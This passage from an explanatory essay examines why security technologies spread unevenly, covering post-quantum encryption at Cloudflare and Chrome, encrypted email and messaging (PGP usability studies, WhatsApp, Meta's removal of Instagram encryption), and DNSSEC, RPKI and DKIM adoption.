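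The two columns can't be subtracted from each other because Cloudflare Radar's dashboard, *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*, counts requests on the browser side but servers on the origin side. If the busiest origin servers have upgraded, far more than 15% of requests could be protected all the way from browser to origin. Cloudflare also answers some requests from stored copies without contacting the origin.

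A better comparison is between two groups of servers. Jan Schaumann, who regularly scans popular websites, found that 39% of their public-facing servers supported the upgrade in September 2025, about ten times the share of Cloudflare's origins a month later. Many of these servers belong to large providers, such as Amazon, Google and Squarespace, that can upgrade all their customers at once. Popular sites probably also have better technical staff than the average Cloudflare customer, which would explain some of the difference.

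### Why origins lagged

Cloudflare has supported the new method on origin connections since September 2023, so any operator who upgraded an origin server after that could use it immediately, without waiting for other operators. The threshold model's network effect therefore can't explain the delay.

Part of the gap is due to delay. OpenSSL, an encryption library that many servers use, turned the upgrade on by default only in April 2025, a year after Chrome. Browsers also update themselves, while many servers run old software until somebody schedules an update. Origin support roughly quadrupled in the year to September 2026 as newer software spread.

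Updating the software doesn't always enable post-quantum encryption. Westerbaan (2026) warns in *Let's stay encrypted* that many published "best practice" configurations accidentally disable it, because they predate it and permit only the algorithms they list by name. An operator who once followed expert advice can therefore be less protected than one who left the settings alone.

The upgrade also caused technical trouble, though on both connections. With ML-KEM, the opening message carries 1,216 bytes of key material instead of 32, which can push it beyond a single network packet. Some older equipment works only if the message fits in one. Cloudflare thinks Chrome would have started its rollout about five years earlier without this problem. Google could contact the makers of faulty equipment and wait until failures were rare enough. On the origin side, 0.34% of servers failed a test with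 the larger message, enough to stop Cloudflare from switching everyone over.

For years Cloudflare instead opened connections to origin servers with the old method, while indicating that it also supported the new one. Many servers that could have used the new method accepted the old one, so those connections were not upgraded. In September 2026, Cloudflare began testing each origin separately and opening with the new method wherever it worked. Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit report in *Automatic Key Exchange* that post-quantum connections to the tested origins rose from about 25 billion to 45 billion a day, and they attribute a significant part of the rise to this change. This is the most direct evidence that defaults matter, since many of these servers already had the necessary software and their operators did nothing. However, Cloudflare could only upgrade connections to origins that supported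 the new method, which were just 12.8% of the total at the time.

The remaining operators have little reason to hurry. As with plain HTTP, the harm would fall mostly on visitors, but here it would come years later, and no one would be able to tell which server was at fault. Upgrading can also take a lot of work. In 2023 Cloudflare asked all its engineering teams to stop and upgrade the company's internal connections, and this became its largest post-quantum project. Many teams found that routine updates had already upgraded their connections, but confirming this took time.

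### Certificates have barely begun

Browser makers and Cloudflare deployed post-quantum key agreement quickly but have been much slower to replace certificates. Westerbaan's March 2026 slide on post-quantum certificate deployment read "(nothing)". Since the same companies are involved in both, the difference must come largely from the technology and from how urgent they thought each change was.

The main technical problem with post-quantum certificates is their size. A first visit to Cloudflare's website involves five signatures and two public keys. Most belong to the chain of certificates used to verify the site's identity, and two of the signatures come from public logs that help outsiders catch wrongly issued certificates. Replacing all of them with ML-DSA, the leading post-quantum signature, adds about 15 kilobytes, while the median certificate chain today is 3.2 kilobytes. In a 2021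 experiment with artificially enlarged chains, Cloudflare found that some software and network equipment failed above 10 kilobytes. Adding 9 kilobytes slowed connection set-up by about 15%. Chrome's limit for such a slowdown is 10%, and the key agreement upgrade had already caused a 4% slowdown. Cloudflare expected most operators to leave post-quantum certificates off unless they became nearly as fast as the current ones.

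Chrome and Cloudflare's preferred solution is to sign certificates in batches. With Merkle Tree Certificates, an authority adds many sites' records to a log and signs a summary of the whole log. The browser fetches the signed summary separately and reuses it, so each site only has to send its own signature and a proof of under 800 bytes that its record is in the log. Let's Encrypt chose the same design in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026). Cloudflare plans to start issuing these certificates for free in early 2027, but browser makers must first agree to trust it as an authority. It has applied to four of their approval programmes, according to Zorz's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026).

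Even then, a site that gets a new certificate gains little while browsers still accept the old kind. An attacker with a quantum computer could forge an old-style certificate for the site, and the browser couldn't reject it without also rejecting every site that hasn't upgraded. Bob had the same problem with unsigned messages in Ozment and Schechter's model. A site could tell browsers to accept only new certificates from it in future, much as HSTS does for encryption, but this wouldn't protect a visitor's first connection.

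### December 2026

The case for leaving certificates until later depended on the assumption that attackers would need a quantum computer to forge them. That assumption began to look less safe on December 2, 2026, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

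Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies moved up their migrations from several years away to the first half of 2027. Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the findings are, or whether they make certificates easier to forge.

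The new standards are also open to some doubt. Shortly before the agencies' announcement, Anthropic published separate research on lattices, the basis of both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the company as saying the results have no practical consequences today but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". This strengthens the argument for pairing ML-KEM with an older method. Ristic explains that the NSA objects to such pairings and that the disagreement has divided the internet's standards body.

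Cloudflare (2026) responded on December 3 by moving its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research. The 2029 target, which Cloudflare (2026) set in April, was already an acceleration. The new deadline covers its own products and infrastructure. Cloudflare will also require critical suppliers to protect its data with post-quantum cryptography, but it doesn't require customers to upgrade their origin servers.

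Chrome's response affects many more organisations. From March 15, 2027, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, a common elliptic curve. Visitors to any site whose certificate depends on such a key will see a full-page warning, a much harsher penalty than Chrome's old "Not secure" label. Authorities must issue certificates from other keys, and site owners have just over three months to install them. Owners whose sites renew certificates automatically may need to do very little.

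Chrome's deadline won't complete the migration, because the replacement doesn't have to be post-quantum. Google asks only for an authority key that isn't P-256, preferably one that meets an older US government standard. The NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap for systems that can't yet upgrade, and doesn't say in its guidance that the methods it wants removed are broken. Chrome also checks only the certificate it receives from Cloudflare, so its deadline doesn't push anyone to upgrade the connection to the origin.

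These company deadlines are years earlier than the legal ones. A June 2026 executive order gives US agencies until 2030 to upgrade key agreement and until 2031 to upgrade signatures on their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish everything else. Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI face no stated penalty if they miss their own dates, but a site that misses Chrome's date will lose visitors.

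## End-to-end encryption: email and messaging compared

HTTPS protects a message only on its way to the company that runs the service. Outsiders on the network can't read what someone types into Gmail in a browser, but Google can, and so can anyone who breaks into Google's servers. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device encrypts the message and only the recipient's device can decrypt it, so the companies that carry and store it hold only scrambled text. Those companies usually still know who is writing to whom, and anyone who gets into either person's phone can read the messages.

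Email users have been able to encrypt their messages end to end since 1991, when the encryption program PGP came out, but few have done so. *Securing Email* (Clark, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) reports that 3.7 billion people had email accounts in 2017. WhatsApp, by contrast, had brought end-to-end encryption to over a billion users by April 2016.

### What each user has to do

PGP gives each user two keys. Anyone can use a person's public key to encrypt a message, but only the matching private key will decrypt it. Before Alice can send Bob an encrypted email, the two of them have to get through several steps:

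1. Alice and Bob each install PGP software and generate a pair of keys.
2. Bob publishes his public key, and Alice finds it.
3. Alice checks that the key is really Bob's, because an impostor could publish one under his name.
4. Alice remembers to encrypt the message, and does so with Bob's public key instead of her own.
5. Bob decrypts it with his private key, which he must not have lost, using a passphrase he must not have forgotten.

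Alice has to find and check another key for each new person she writes to. If Bob loses his private key and has no backup, he can never again read the messages people encrypted for him.

Alice can message Bob on WhatsApp without managing keys herself, because the app creates hers and gets Bob's from WhatsApp's server. She can check Bob's key by comparing a 60-digit code with him. This check is optional, but if she skips it, she is trusting WhatsApp not to give her a false key.

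Companies and governments have had more success with S/MIME, the other main standard for encrypted email, which relies on certificates. Clark and colleagues say organisations adopted it where they had trade secrets to protect or regulations to follow. Their IT staff can set it up for everyone, and colleagues can easily find each other's keys when one organisation runs the whole system. SSH spread for much the same reason. But S/MIME inside a company does little to help an employee write privately to someone outside it.

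### The "Johnny" studies

*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) tested whether ordinary people could use PGP. The study used version 5.0 because its interface was good by the standards of other software. Twelve experienced email users played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five colleagues. Only four succeeded, two of them after fairly explicit hints from a researcher posing as a colleague.

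Most of the others didn't understand what the keys were for. Of the eleven who worked out how to encrypt anything, seven used only their own public keys to encrypt messages to their colleagues, who couldn't read them. Three people sent the secret with no encryption. Two noticed the mistake at once, but the third seemed to think PGP had encrypted the message automatically, as WhatsApp does now.

*Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (Ruoti, Andersen et al., 2015) ran a similar test with Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail. It recruited 20 students in ten pairs of friends. In each pair, one friend had to send sensitive tax details and the other had to reply with an encrypted confirmation code. One pair succeeded. They took the full 45 minutes, and one of them had already learned about public keys. Seven pairs encrypted with the sender's own key, the same mistake participants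 made in 1999. One student emailed a friend his private key and its password, which would have let the friend read everything encrypted for the student.

The two tests differed, so the lower success rate doesn't mean that PGP had become harder to use. In 1999 the colleagues' keys were already on a server, whereas in 2015 both friends started with nothing and had less time. The later test is probably more realistic, since most people who receive a first encrypted email don't have PGP yet. Ten pairs of students are too few for a precise failure rate, but the result leaves little doubt that most beginners would have failed.

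### Is difficulty the main obstacle?

*Secure Email* (2021), another usability study, found that PGP still needed many set-up steps, but that one tool, FlowCrypt, solved nearly all the problems participants had met. Encrypted email stayed rare even so, which suggests that difficulty was not the only problem.

*Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools* (Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 60 people in Britain about the communication tools they used or had given up. Participants complained about usability, but it was seldom their main reason for dropping a tool. Whether their contacts used it mattered most, and 50 of the 60 said the tools they used most were the ones most of their contacts had. Some iPhone owners thought Apple's iMessage was more secure than WhatsApp, but used WhatsApp even with other iPhone owners because they didn't want to keep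 switching between two apps.

This is the network effect from the threshold model, and it is a serious problem for anyone launching a new secure messenger. The first users get strong encryption but have almost nobody to talk to. Each new secure app can also worsen the problem by splitting privacy-minded people into smaller groups.

Mistaken beliefs were another obstacle. All but three participants could not explain how end-to-end encryption differs from encryption that lets the provider read messages. Fifty-four thought that providers could read everything, so they saw little point in choosing a secure tool. Most participants also ranked ordinary text messages as safer than instant messages, although several instant messengers have end-to-end encryption and text messages do not. Some relied on their own tricks. One woman sent a four-digit PIN over Telegram by putting two digits in a normal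 chat and two in an encrypted "secret chat", believing that nobody could connect them.

Telegram's secret chats also show how opt-in protection fails even among people who have it on their phones. None of the Telegram users in the study routinely used them. Secret chats didn't work for groups, and people found switching to them a nuisance or forgot to do it. The woman with the PIN had joined Telegram because her father recommended it as secure.

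The interviews also cast doubt on public scorecards, one of New America's nine ingredients. Researchers showed participants a scorecard that rated messengers on seven security criteria. Participants misunderstood four and counted the other three against a product. For instance, they thought publishing an app's code made it less secure, although outside experts need the code to check the app's security. A scorecard may still embarrass companies into improving, but these participants couldn't have used one to choose an app.

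The study doesn't show how much usability matters for email, because none of the 60 participants used a PGP tool and the apps they compared were already fairly easy to use. Two-thirds were students, and the researchers deliberately left out groups at special risk, such as journalists and activists. Together with the Johnny studies, it suggests that difficulty was enough to keep most people away from PGP, but that an easy app still won't attract them unless their friends are on it. WhatsApp avoided both problems by adding encryption to an app that people and their friends already used.

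### One company and many providers

WhatsApp could do this because it supplied the software at both ends of every conversation. *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* (moxie0, 2016) reports that the change took about a year and covered phones as old as Nokia's S40 models. moxie0 is Moxie Marlinspike, whose company, Open Whisper Systems, developed the encryption method that WhatsApp adopted.

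WhatsApp switched to end-to-end encryption in stages. Once Alice's app detected that Bob's could encrypt, it would no longer send him anything unencrypted, even if his app later appeared to be an old version. This kept attackers from faking an old version to get readable messages. WhatsApp planned to let the old versions expire, after which new ones would neither send nor accept unencrypted messages. In Ozment and Schechter's model, Bob couldn't reject unsigned messages without cutting himself off from everyone who hadn't upgraded. WhatsApp could solve this for all its users by setting a date for old versions to stop working.

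Nobody can set such a date for email. Any provider can exchange mail with any other, so end-to-end encryption would need a way to find and check a stranger's key across many unconnected organisations. Clark and colleagues add two practical difficulties. Providers read messages to filter out spam and malicious attachments, and this filtering matters more for email because anyone can write to anyone. Providers also store people's mail and search it for them, which currently requires readable text.

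Providers have made more progress with protections that don't involve the user. The largest ones encrypt mail as it travels between their servers, though many smaller organisations lag behind. An attacker can also easily defeat this encryption by altering the message in which the two servers agree to use it. Clark and colleagues cite research that found such interference left 20% of incoming Gmail messages unencrypted in seven countries. Even when the encryption works, both providers can still read the mail.

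moxie0 (2016), in *Reflections*, made a more general argument from this contrast. Marlinspike wrote that systems run by many independent providers become "stuck in time", because an improvement is of little use until everyone adopts it. He runs his own mail server, and said that this freedom was also why his email would probably never have end-to-end encryption. A reply, *An Objection to 'The ecosystem is moving'*, accuses him of choosing his examples carefully, since the web is just as decentralised and nobody suggests giving up on it.

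The spread of HTTPS supports the reply, up to a point. Millions of independent sites did change, but a few browser makers were pushing them, and visitors never had to manage a key. Marlinspike's argument also depends on email being less concentrated than it is. He says himself that nearly every email he sends or receives has Gmail at the other end. Google could therefore have given a large share of the world's email users automatic keys, at least for writing to one another. But Google would have needed another way to filter and search their mail, so the number of providers is probably only part of the explanation.

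Messages between iPhones and Android phones show that separate companies can agree on end-to-end encryption, if slowly. Apple and Google each had it within their own systems for years, but not for chats between the two. On May 11, 2026, Apple's *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today in beta* (2026) announced that these chats were starting to get encryption through RCS, the format that is replacing SMS text messages. Weber (2026) made the same announcement for Google in *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today for Android and iPhone*.

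The encryption is on by default, and a lock icon shows when it is working. The iPhone needs iOS 26.5, and the Android phone needs the latest Google Messages. MacRumors' *iOS 26.5 Brings End-to-End Encryption to iPhone-Android RCS Messages* (2026) adds that both people's mobile carriers must support the newest version of RCS. A carrier that is slow to upgrade can therefore leave its customers' iPhone-Android chats unprotected, even with people on other carriers. Even so, Apple and Google needed cooperation from far fewer companies than a similar plan for email would.

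### WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram

Meta owns three large messaging services and has treated encryption differently in each. WhatsApp turned it on for everyone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, estimated in 2016 that this gave hundreds of millions of people end-to-end encryption for the first time.

Facebook Messenger began offering end-to-end encryption in the same year, but only as an opt-in mode called "secret conversations". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2019 that he wanted end-to-end encryption to be the default across the company's services. Messenger made the change in December 2023, and Popular Science's *Default end-to-end encryption is finally coming to Messenger and Facebook* reports that it would take months to reach the app's more than one billion users. The change didn't cover group chats. The Hacker News (2023) described encryption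 for groups as still in testing, and in May 2026 EFF was still waiting for it.

Instagram never encrypted messages end to end by default. From 2023, some users could turn encryption on for individual chats. The option was missing in many places, and Wicho's *Instagram se baja los pantalones y eliminará el cifrado* (2026) found it missing from a Spanish account. According to MacRumors' *PSA* (2026), Instagram quietly edited a help page in March 2026 to say that the feature would end on May 8, and it did. Meta told people with encrypted chats to download anything they wanted to keep. Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back* notes that the company hadn't explained what would happen to anything they didn't download.

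In Engadget's *Meta is killing end-to-end encryption in Instagram DMs*, a Meta spokesperson explains the decision by saying that "very few people were opting in". The company suggested WhatsApp to anyone who wanted encrypted chats.

EFF agrees that people rarely used the feature but disputes what this proves, because turning it on took four steps and few people knew it existed. EFF also quotes a 2022 paper in which Meta said it was working to bring encryption "by default across Messenger and Instagram DMs". Open Terms Archive's *Built to fail* argues that low use was the predictable result of Instagram's design choices, so it is weak evidence about demand. The Global Encryption Coalition (2026), whose steering committee includes Mozilla and the Internet Society, asked Meta to reverse the decision and make encryption the default.

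The critics have the stronger argument. Few people turn on opt-in security features, almost regardless of their merit, as with Firefox's HTTPS-only mode and Telegram's secret chats. If Meta had judged demand for encryption on Messenger by how many people opted in, it would probably have dropped it there too. Low use does mean that the option was protecting few people, and maintaining it must have taken some effort. Those are fair reasons to drop an opt-in feature, but Meta could equally have made encryption the default.

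WhatsApp, which Meta advises people to use, is only a partial substitute because it works through phone numbers, while people on Instagram often know each other only by username. They would have to exchange numbers and move the conversation, which is the kind of effort that participants in Abu-Salma and colleagues' study avoided.

Strangers can approach each other on Instagram, as they can by email, and default end-to-end encryption would also have left Meta with fewer ways to detect abuse, because it couldn't have read the messages. Meta didn't give this as its reason, but it is the main argument governments make against encryption.

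### Pressure from governments

A provider that can read its users' messages can search them for images of child abuse or hand them to the police. With end-to-end encryption, it can do neither unless it changes the product. Governments and child-safety organisations therefore object that encryption lets serious harm go undetected, as Khaleej Times' *Instagram to remove end-to-end encrypted DMs* reports. Supporters of encryption answer that it also keeps out criminals and abusive governments, and that a company can't build a way in that only well-meaning officials will use.

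This pressure seems to have delayed encryption on Messenger. Tech Edition's *Meta to remove end-to-end encryption option from Instagram direct messages* quotes court testimony in which Zuckerberg called safety concerns "a large part of the reason why it took so long" to introduce default encryption. A chief executive in court has an incentive to present a delay as caution. Lovejoy (2026), in *Instagram encryption U-turn leaves us all more vulnerable*, recalls that Meta had also said for years that the work was technically hard. Both explanations could be true, but we can't tell from them how much sooner Messenger would have switched without the pressure.

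Governments can also get companies to withdraw a protection. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new users in Britain its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud data, after press reports of a secret government order for access. It is unclear whether similar pressure influenced Instagram's decision. Wicho's headline presents that decision as a surrender, but Meta gave low use as its reason.

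A service run by one company is more vulnerable to this pressure than PGP. Meta's central control of WhatsApp let it encrypt everyone's messages, but it also means that a government that wants to weaken the encryption can threaten a single company with fines or a ban. PGP users hold their own keys and can choose among programs from many developers, so no single order would reach them all.

### How easily a company can reverse course

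Marlinspike acknowledged in 2016 that a company with this much control could just as easily make changes that hurt its users. He thought competition would limit the danger, because messaging apps identify people by phone number, so users can take their contacts to a rival, and he had seen market leaders replaced before. The interviews suggest that leaving is harder than he thought, because another app, though quick to install, is of little use until a person's friends install it too.

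Making encryption the default may protect it from removal better than competition does. Open Terms Archive argues that Meta would find encryption technically and politically hard to remove from WhatsApp, where everyone has had it since 2016. Most Instagram users didn't have encryption, so few had reason to complain when Meta removed it. Nobody has tested the claim about WhatsApp, but it would explain why Meta dropped encryption from the one service where it had remained opt-in.

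Instagram users who valued end-to-end encryption had no way to keep it when Meta withdrew it. In November 2026 Meta launched Direct, a separate app for Instagram messages. *Meta launches messaging app for teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes it as almost identical to an app Meta tried in 2017. *Meta's new Direct app raises fresh privacy questions* (GadgetBond, 2026) cites the withdrawal of encryption as a reason for concern about Direct. A gatekeeper such as Meta can remove a protection as well as spread it, and the people who rely on it may have no say in either decision.

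## Securing internet names and routes: DNSSEC and RPKI

No company controls the two systems that direct internet traffic the way Meta controls WhatsApp and Instagram. The domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into a numeric address, and the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) finds a route to that address across networks. Their designers included no way to check that the information was true. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS records to allow this check, and RPKI does the same for routes with signed records of who may announce which addresses. RPKI records now cover most of the internet's routes, but only about 7% of domain names have working DNSSEC signatures.

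### Forged answers and false routes

A phone or laptop usually sends its name lookups to a resolver, a server run by the user's internet provider or by a company such as Google or Cloudflare. The resolver gets the answer from the servers responsible for that name and keeps a copy for later queries. In 1990 a researcher reported that an attacker could plant a false address in the stored copy. Anyone using that resolver could then type the right name and reach the attacker's server.

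BGP has a similar weakness. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and each announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. The neighbours pass this on, but the protocol doesn't verify that a network is entitled to the addresses it announces. If one network announces another's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, some of the traffic meant for those addresses goes to the wrong place.

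Attackers can combine the two weaknesses, because anyone who receives the queries meant for a name server can answer them falsely. Ayuda.la's *RPKI in Latin America* describes how thieves hijacked the addresses of Amazon's domain name service in 2018 and stole cryptocurrency for two hours.

### How DNSSEC works

Domain names form a hierarchy. The root of the system lists the servers for .com, and those list the servers for example.com. DNSSEC adds a chain of signatures that follows the same path. SSAC's *DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Record Automation* (2026), a report from the security committee of ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, sets out two steps for protecting a domain:

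1. The company that runs the domain's name servers signs its records with a private key, and publishes the signatures and the matching public key.
2. The registry that runs .com publishes a fingerprint of that public key, called a DS record, and signs it.

The root holds a similar fingerprint for .com. A resolver that checks signatures starts with a built-in copy of the root's public key, uses it to verify .com's key, then uses .com's key to verify example.com's. If a signature fails, the resolver returns an error instead of an address. If .com has no DS record for example.com, the resolver treats the domain as unsigned and accepts whatever answer arrives.

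Fewer than half of signed domains have the link from the registry, according to *Towards an Industry Best Practice for DS Automation* (Jantzen and Thomassen, 2025), and without it the signatures protect almost nobody. To create the link, the owner normally has to copy the key details from the company that runs the name servers to the registrar, the company that sold the name, which then forwards them to the registry. The owner may have to do this again whenever that key changes. A registrar that also runs the name servers can do all of this itself.

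Even when the DNSSEC chain is complete, its protection usually stops at the resolver. *A Survey and Evaluation Framework for Secure DNS Resolution* (2025) notes that DNSSEC leaves the connection between the user's device and the resolver open to attack.

### How RPKI works

With RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record naming the network that may announce it. The record also limits how small a piece of the block that network may announce separately. The regional registries that hand out addresses vouch for these records. Other networks download and verify them, and routers compare each incoming announcement with the verified records. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) gives the technical details.

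Suppose a university publishes a record authorizing network 64500 to announce its addresses. If network 64501 announces them instead, the announcement is invalid, and networks that filter out invalid routes will drop it. If the university had published no record, routers would mark the route "not found" and accept it, because dropping every route without a record would cut off much of the internet.

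The comparison covers only the network where a route supposedly starts. An attacker can still announce a false path that ends at network 64500, and the filter will let it through. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) cites a recent analysis of four classes of routing attack that these checks miss.

### Neither half does much alone

According to CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana*, about 99% of the users in one measurement in Ghana had resolvers that could check DNSSEC signatures. But Ghana's .gh domain is unsigned, so resolvers can't verify names ending in .gh through a complete chain of signatures from the root. Signed domains elsewhere have the opposite problem, because nearly two thirds of the world's users have resolvers that don't check signatures.

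Geoff Huston, chief scientist at the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, estimated in APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024) that DNSSEC protected about 1% of lookups. The estimate multiplies the share of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver that were for signed names (about 3.2%) by the share of users whose resolvers checked signatures (a third). If every resolver had checked signatures, the protected share would have risen only to 3.2%, and if every domain had been signed, it would have risen only to a third.

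Published adoption figures vary so much because they count different things:

| What was counted | Share |
|---|---|
| DNSSEC checking: users whose resolver checks signatures, 2025 | 36% |
| DNSSEC signing: all domain names, 2025 | 7% |
| DNSSEC signing: the 1,000 most popular domains, 2025 | 18% |
| RPKI records: IPv4 routes with a matching record, February 2026 | 60.3% |
| RPKI filtering: APNIC's measurement points, February 2026 | 26.6% |

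The first two figures come from APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), the third from Jantzen and Thomassen, and the RPKI figures from APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). IPv4 is the older, still common form of internet address. APNIC measures DNSSEC checking by counting the users who can't reach a name with a deliberately broken signature (*How we measure*, 2023). The 36% mostly reflects choices by internet providers, though people often quote it as DNSSEC's adoption rate. The 7% reflects whether domains are signed.

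The share of domain names signed with DNSSEC is growing slowly. Osterweil (2026), in *DNSSEC and Security Workshop*, counted 795,410 more DS records at the end of February 2026 than in early October. With roughly 380 million domain names in total, that pace adds about half a percentage point a year. According to Ipregistry, RPKI covered 67% of announced address blocks by the end of June.

RPKI records also depend on other networks to act on them. APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025) says that they give "limited practical protection" without filtering. But a large network that filters also protects its customers, even those that don't filter, because it doesn't pass false routes on to them. *China Rolls out the ROAs*, from the network monitoring company Kentik, finds that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet. DNSSEC has no similar benefit, because a resolver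 protects only the people who use it.

### Why RPKI overtook DNSSEC

*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) attributes the slow uptake of DNSSEC and RPKI partly to collective action problems, in which nobody gains much by adopting them first. Both technologies share that problem, so it can't explain why one has spread further than the other.

One difference is the harm a mistake can do. DNSSEC signatures expire and keys change, so a working domain can suddenly become unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. Resolvers may also keep a faulty DS record after the owner has corrected it. New guidelines therefore recommend that a changed record expire within 5 to 15 minutes, so that owners can quickly undo an error. APNIC's *To DNSSEC or not?* (2023) argues that signing makes an accidental failure more likely. An owner who doesn't sign avoids that risk and will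 probably never notice an attack that a signature would have stopped.

Changing the root key can slow adoption. ICANN postponed the first change by about a year because many resolvers seemed not to have the new key. SIDN's *Half of all Dutch internet users now have DNSSEC-validating resolvers* reports Huston's view that this delay caused a worldwide dip in DNSSEC validation. The latest change went ahead as planned on October 11, 2026, though ICANN was looking into reports of affected systems (JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026)).

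RPKI mistakes can be just as serious. Kentik reports that a faulty record took North Korea's whole internet offline. But the holder of an address block usually needs to change a record only when its routing changes, and APNIC says operators regard creating one as low-risk. They are more nervous about filtering. About 2% of IPv4 routes conflicted with their records in February 2026, often because the legitimate holder made an error. *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* (2025) explains that a network that drops a route because of such an error loses legitimate traffic and possibly revenue. This is probably why filtering lags so far behind the creation of records.

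Large networks made up for some of that reluctance. IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* reports that Sparkle, which carries traffic between other networks worldwide, began dropping invalid routes in February 2026, which Bell Canada and Deutsche Telekom were already doing. None of them has Chrome's power over the web, but together they can keep a false announcement away from much of the internet. This partly answers TinyFish's claim that routing has no equivalent of a dominant browser.

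Records can also spread quickly when a few organisations hold most of the addresses. Between April and July 2026, China's coverage rose from 4% to 81% as its national registry published records for the country's main internet providers. One record for China Mobile grew from 69 entries to 19,975. Kentik doesn't say whether the government ordered the change, so the rise isn't clear evidence for a mandate.

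Large firms helped DNSSEC too, but mainly by checking signatures rather than by signing their own domains. Around 2019, 17% of users had a resolver that checked signatures, and 15% relied on Google's public resolver. According to Hoffman's *Realities in DNSSEC Deployment*, the total would have been below 5% without Google. Turning on checking usually takes a change of a line or two in a settings file. When the Dutch provider KPN did so, it covered 30–40% of the country's users at once. But in 2024 Huston found that the most heavily used names of Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple were all unsigned.

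Finally, routing failures are easy to see. A misdirected route can take a well-known service offline, and network engineers can trace the network that caused it. China Telecom was involved in several major incidents up to 2019, promised in late 2020 to improve its routing security, and has had no major incidents since, according to Kentik. This improvement came well before China's recent RPKI records, so other safeguards must have caused it, but it suggests that embarrassment can push network operators to act. By contrast, DNSSEC's best-known incidents are mostly outages that DNSSEC caused. One reader of Huston's essay commented that cybercriminals wouldn't notice whether DNSSEC was there.

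### Payments, default signing and mandates

A registrar that runs its customers' name servers can sign thousands of domains at once, so it is a better target for incentives than the individual owner. SIDN, the registry for .nl, rewards registrars for signing, and by early 2023 most .nl names were signed. SIDN also cites an international study of slow-moving internet standards, which found that incentive schemes were among the main influences on adoption. SIDN contributed to that study and runs one of the schemes, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Still, the share of names that are signed is far higher in .nl than the world average, and a small payment per domain could plausibly cover a registrar's costs once signing is automated.

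Default signing seems to have increased adoption in .com as well. The number of signed .com names rose from about 1.5 million at the start of 2020 to about 7 million three years later. A few large registrars probably began signing names for their customers, since it is unlikely that millions of owners separately decided to sign.

When one company handles a domain's registration and another runs its name servers, the owner may have to copy new key details from one to the other. Registries can remove this step by collecting the details directly from the name servers. The old key signs the new one, so the registry can verify the update. Registries in Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic, among others, already do this. APNIC says that most of these registries are in European countries with high DNSSEC use, though this doesn't show how much automation contributed to that use.

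The registry for .com, which accounts for 42% of all domain names, can't adopt automation without ICANN's approval, and so far the approval process has held automation back. The internet's standards body published the guidelines that ICANN's security committee had asked for in July 2026, and the committee now recommends making automation standard practice.

Mandates have mostly worked only for the names they cover. ICANN's contracts require every new top-level domain to be signed, including more than 550 that companies bought for their own brands. Hoffman found that only about 5% of those companies had also signed their matching .com names, which customers were more likely to use. Huston (2023) notes in *To DNSSEC or Not to DNSSEC* that the US government has also told its agencies to sign their domains. With 7% of domains signed, there is little evidence that this brought the wider adoption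 Ozment and Schechter had expected.

CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* checked 905 domains in twelve sectors. Government domains outside the US mandate had the highest signing rate, at 34%, compared with 20% for the largest cloud companies and 3% for sports brands. The article attributes the government figure to institutional habit rather than technical skill. But some of those governments may have signing rules of their own, and a few dozen domains per sector are too few to establish the cause.

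American officials have also considered requirements for routing. TinyFish describes a White House proposal covering federal contractors and recipients of broadband grants, and another by the communications regulator to make large providers draw up risk plans. These measures can't explain RPKI's early growth. RPKI records covered more than half of IPv4 routes by May 2024, according to NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024), when the regulator's plan was still a proposal.

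### DKIM, a signature that mail providers wanted

DKIM, a signature system for email, spread much further than DNSSEC. The sender's mail server signs each outgoing message, and the recipient's server looks up the sender's public key in the DNS and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the signing domain took responsibility for the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. DKIM doesn't hide the message's contents, and users don't have to do anything.

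Cranmer (2015), in *Why email is hard, part 8*, estimated that one to two billion of the world's roughly four billion email addresses used DKIM seven years after its introduction, while PGP had a few hundred thousand users at most. These rough guesses could be off by a factor of ten, but DKIM would still be far ahead. Cranmer attributes DKIM's wider adoption to its narrow design and its use in spam filtering.

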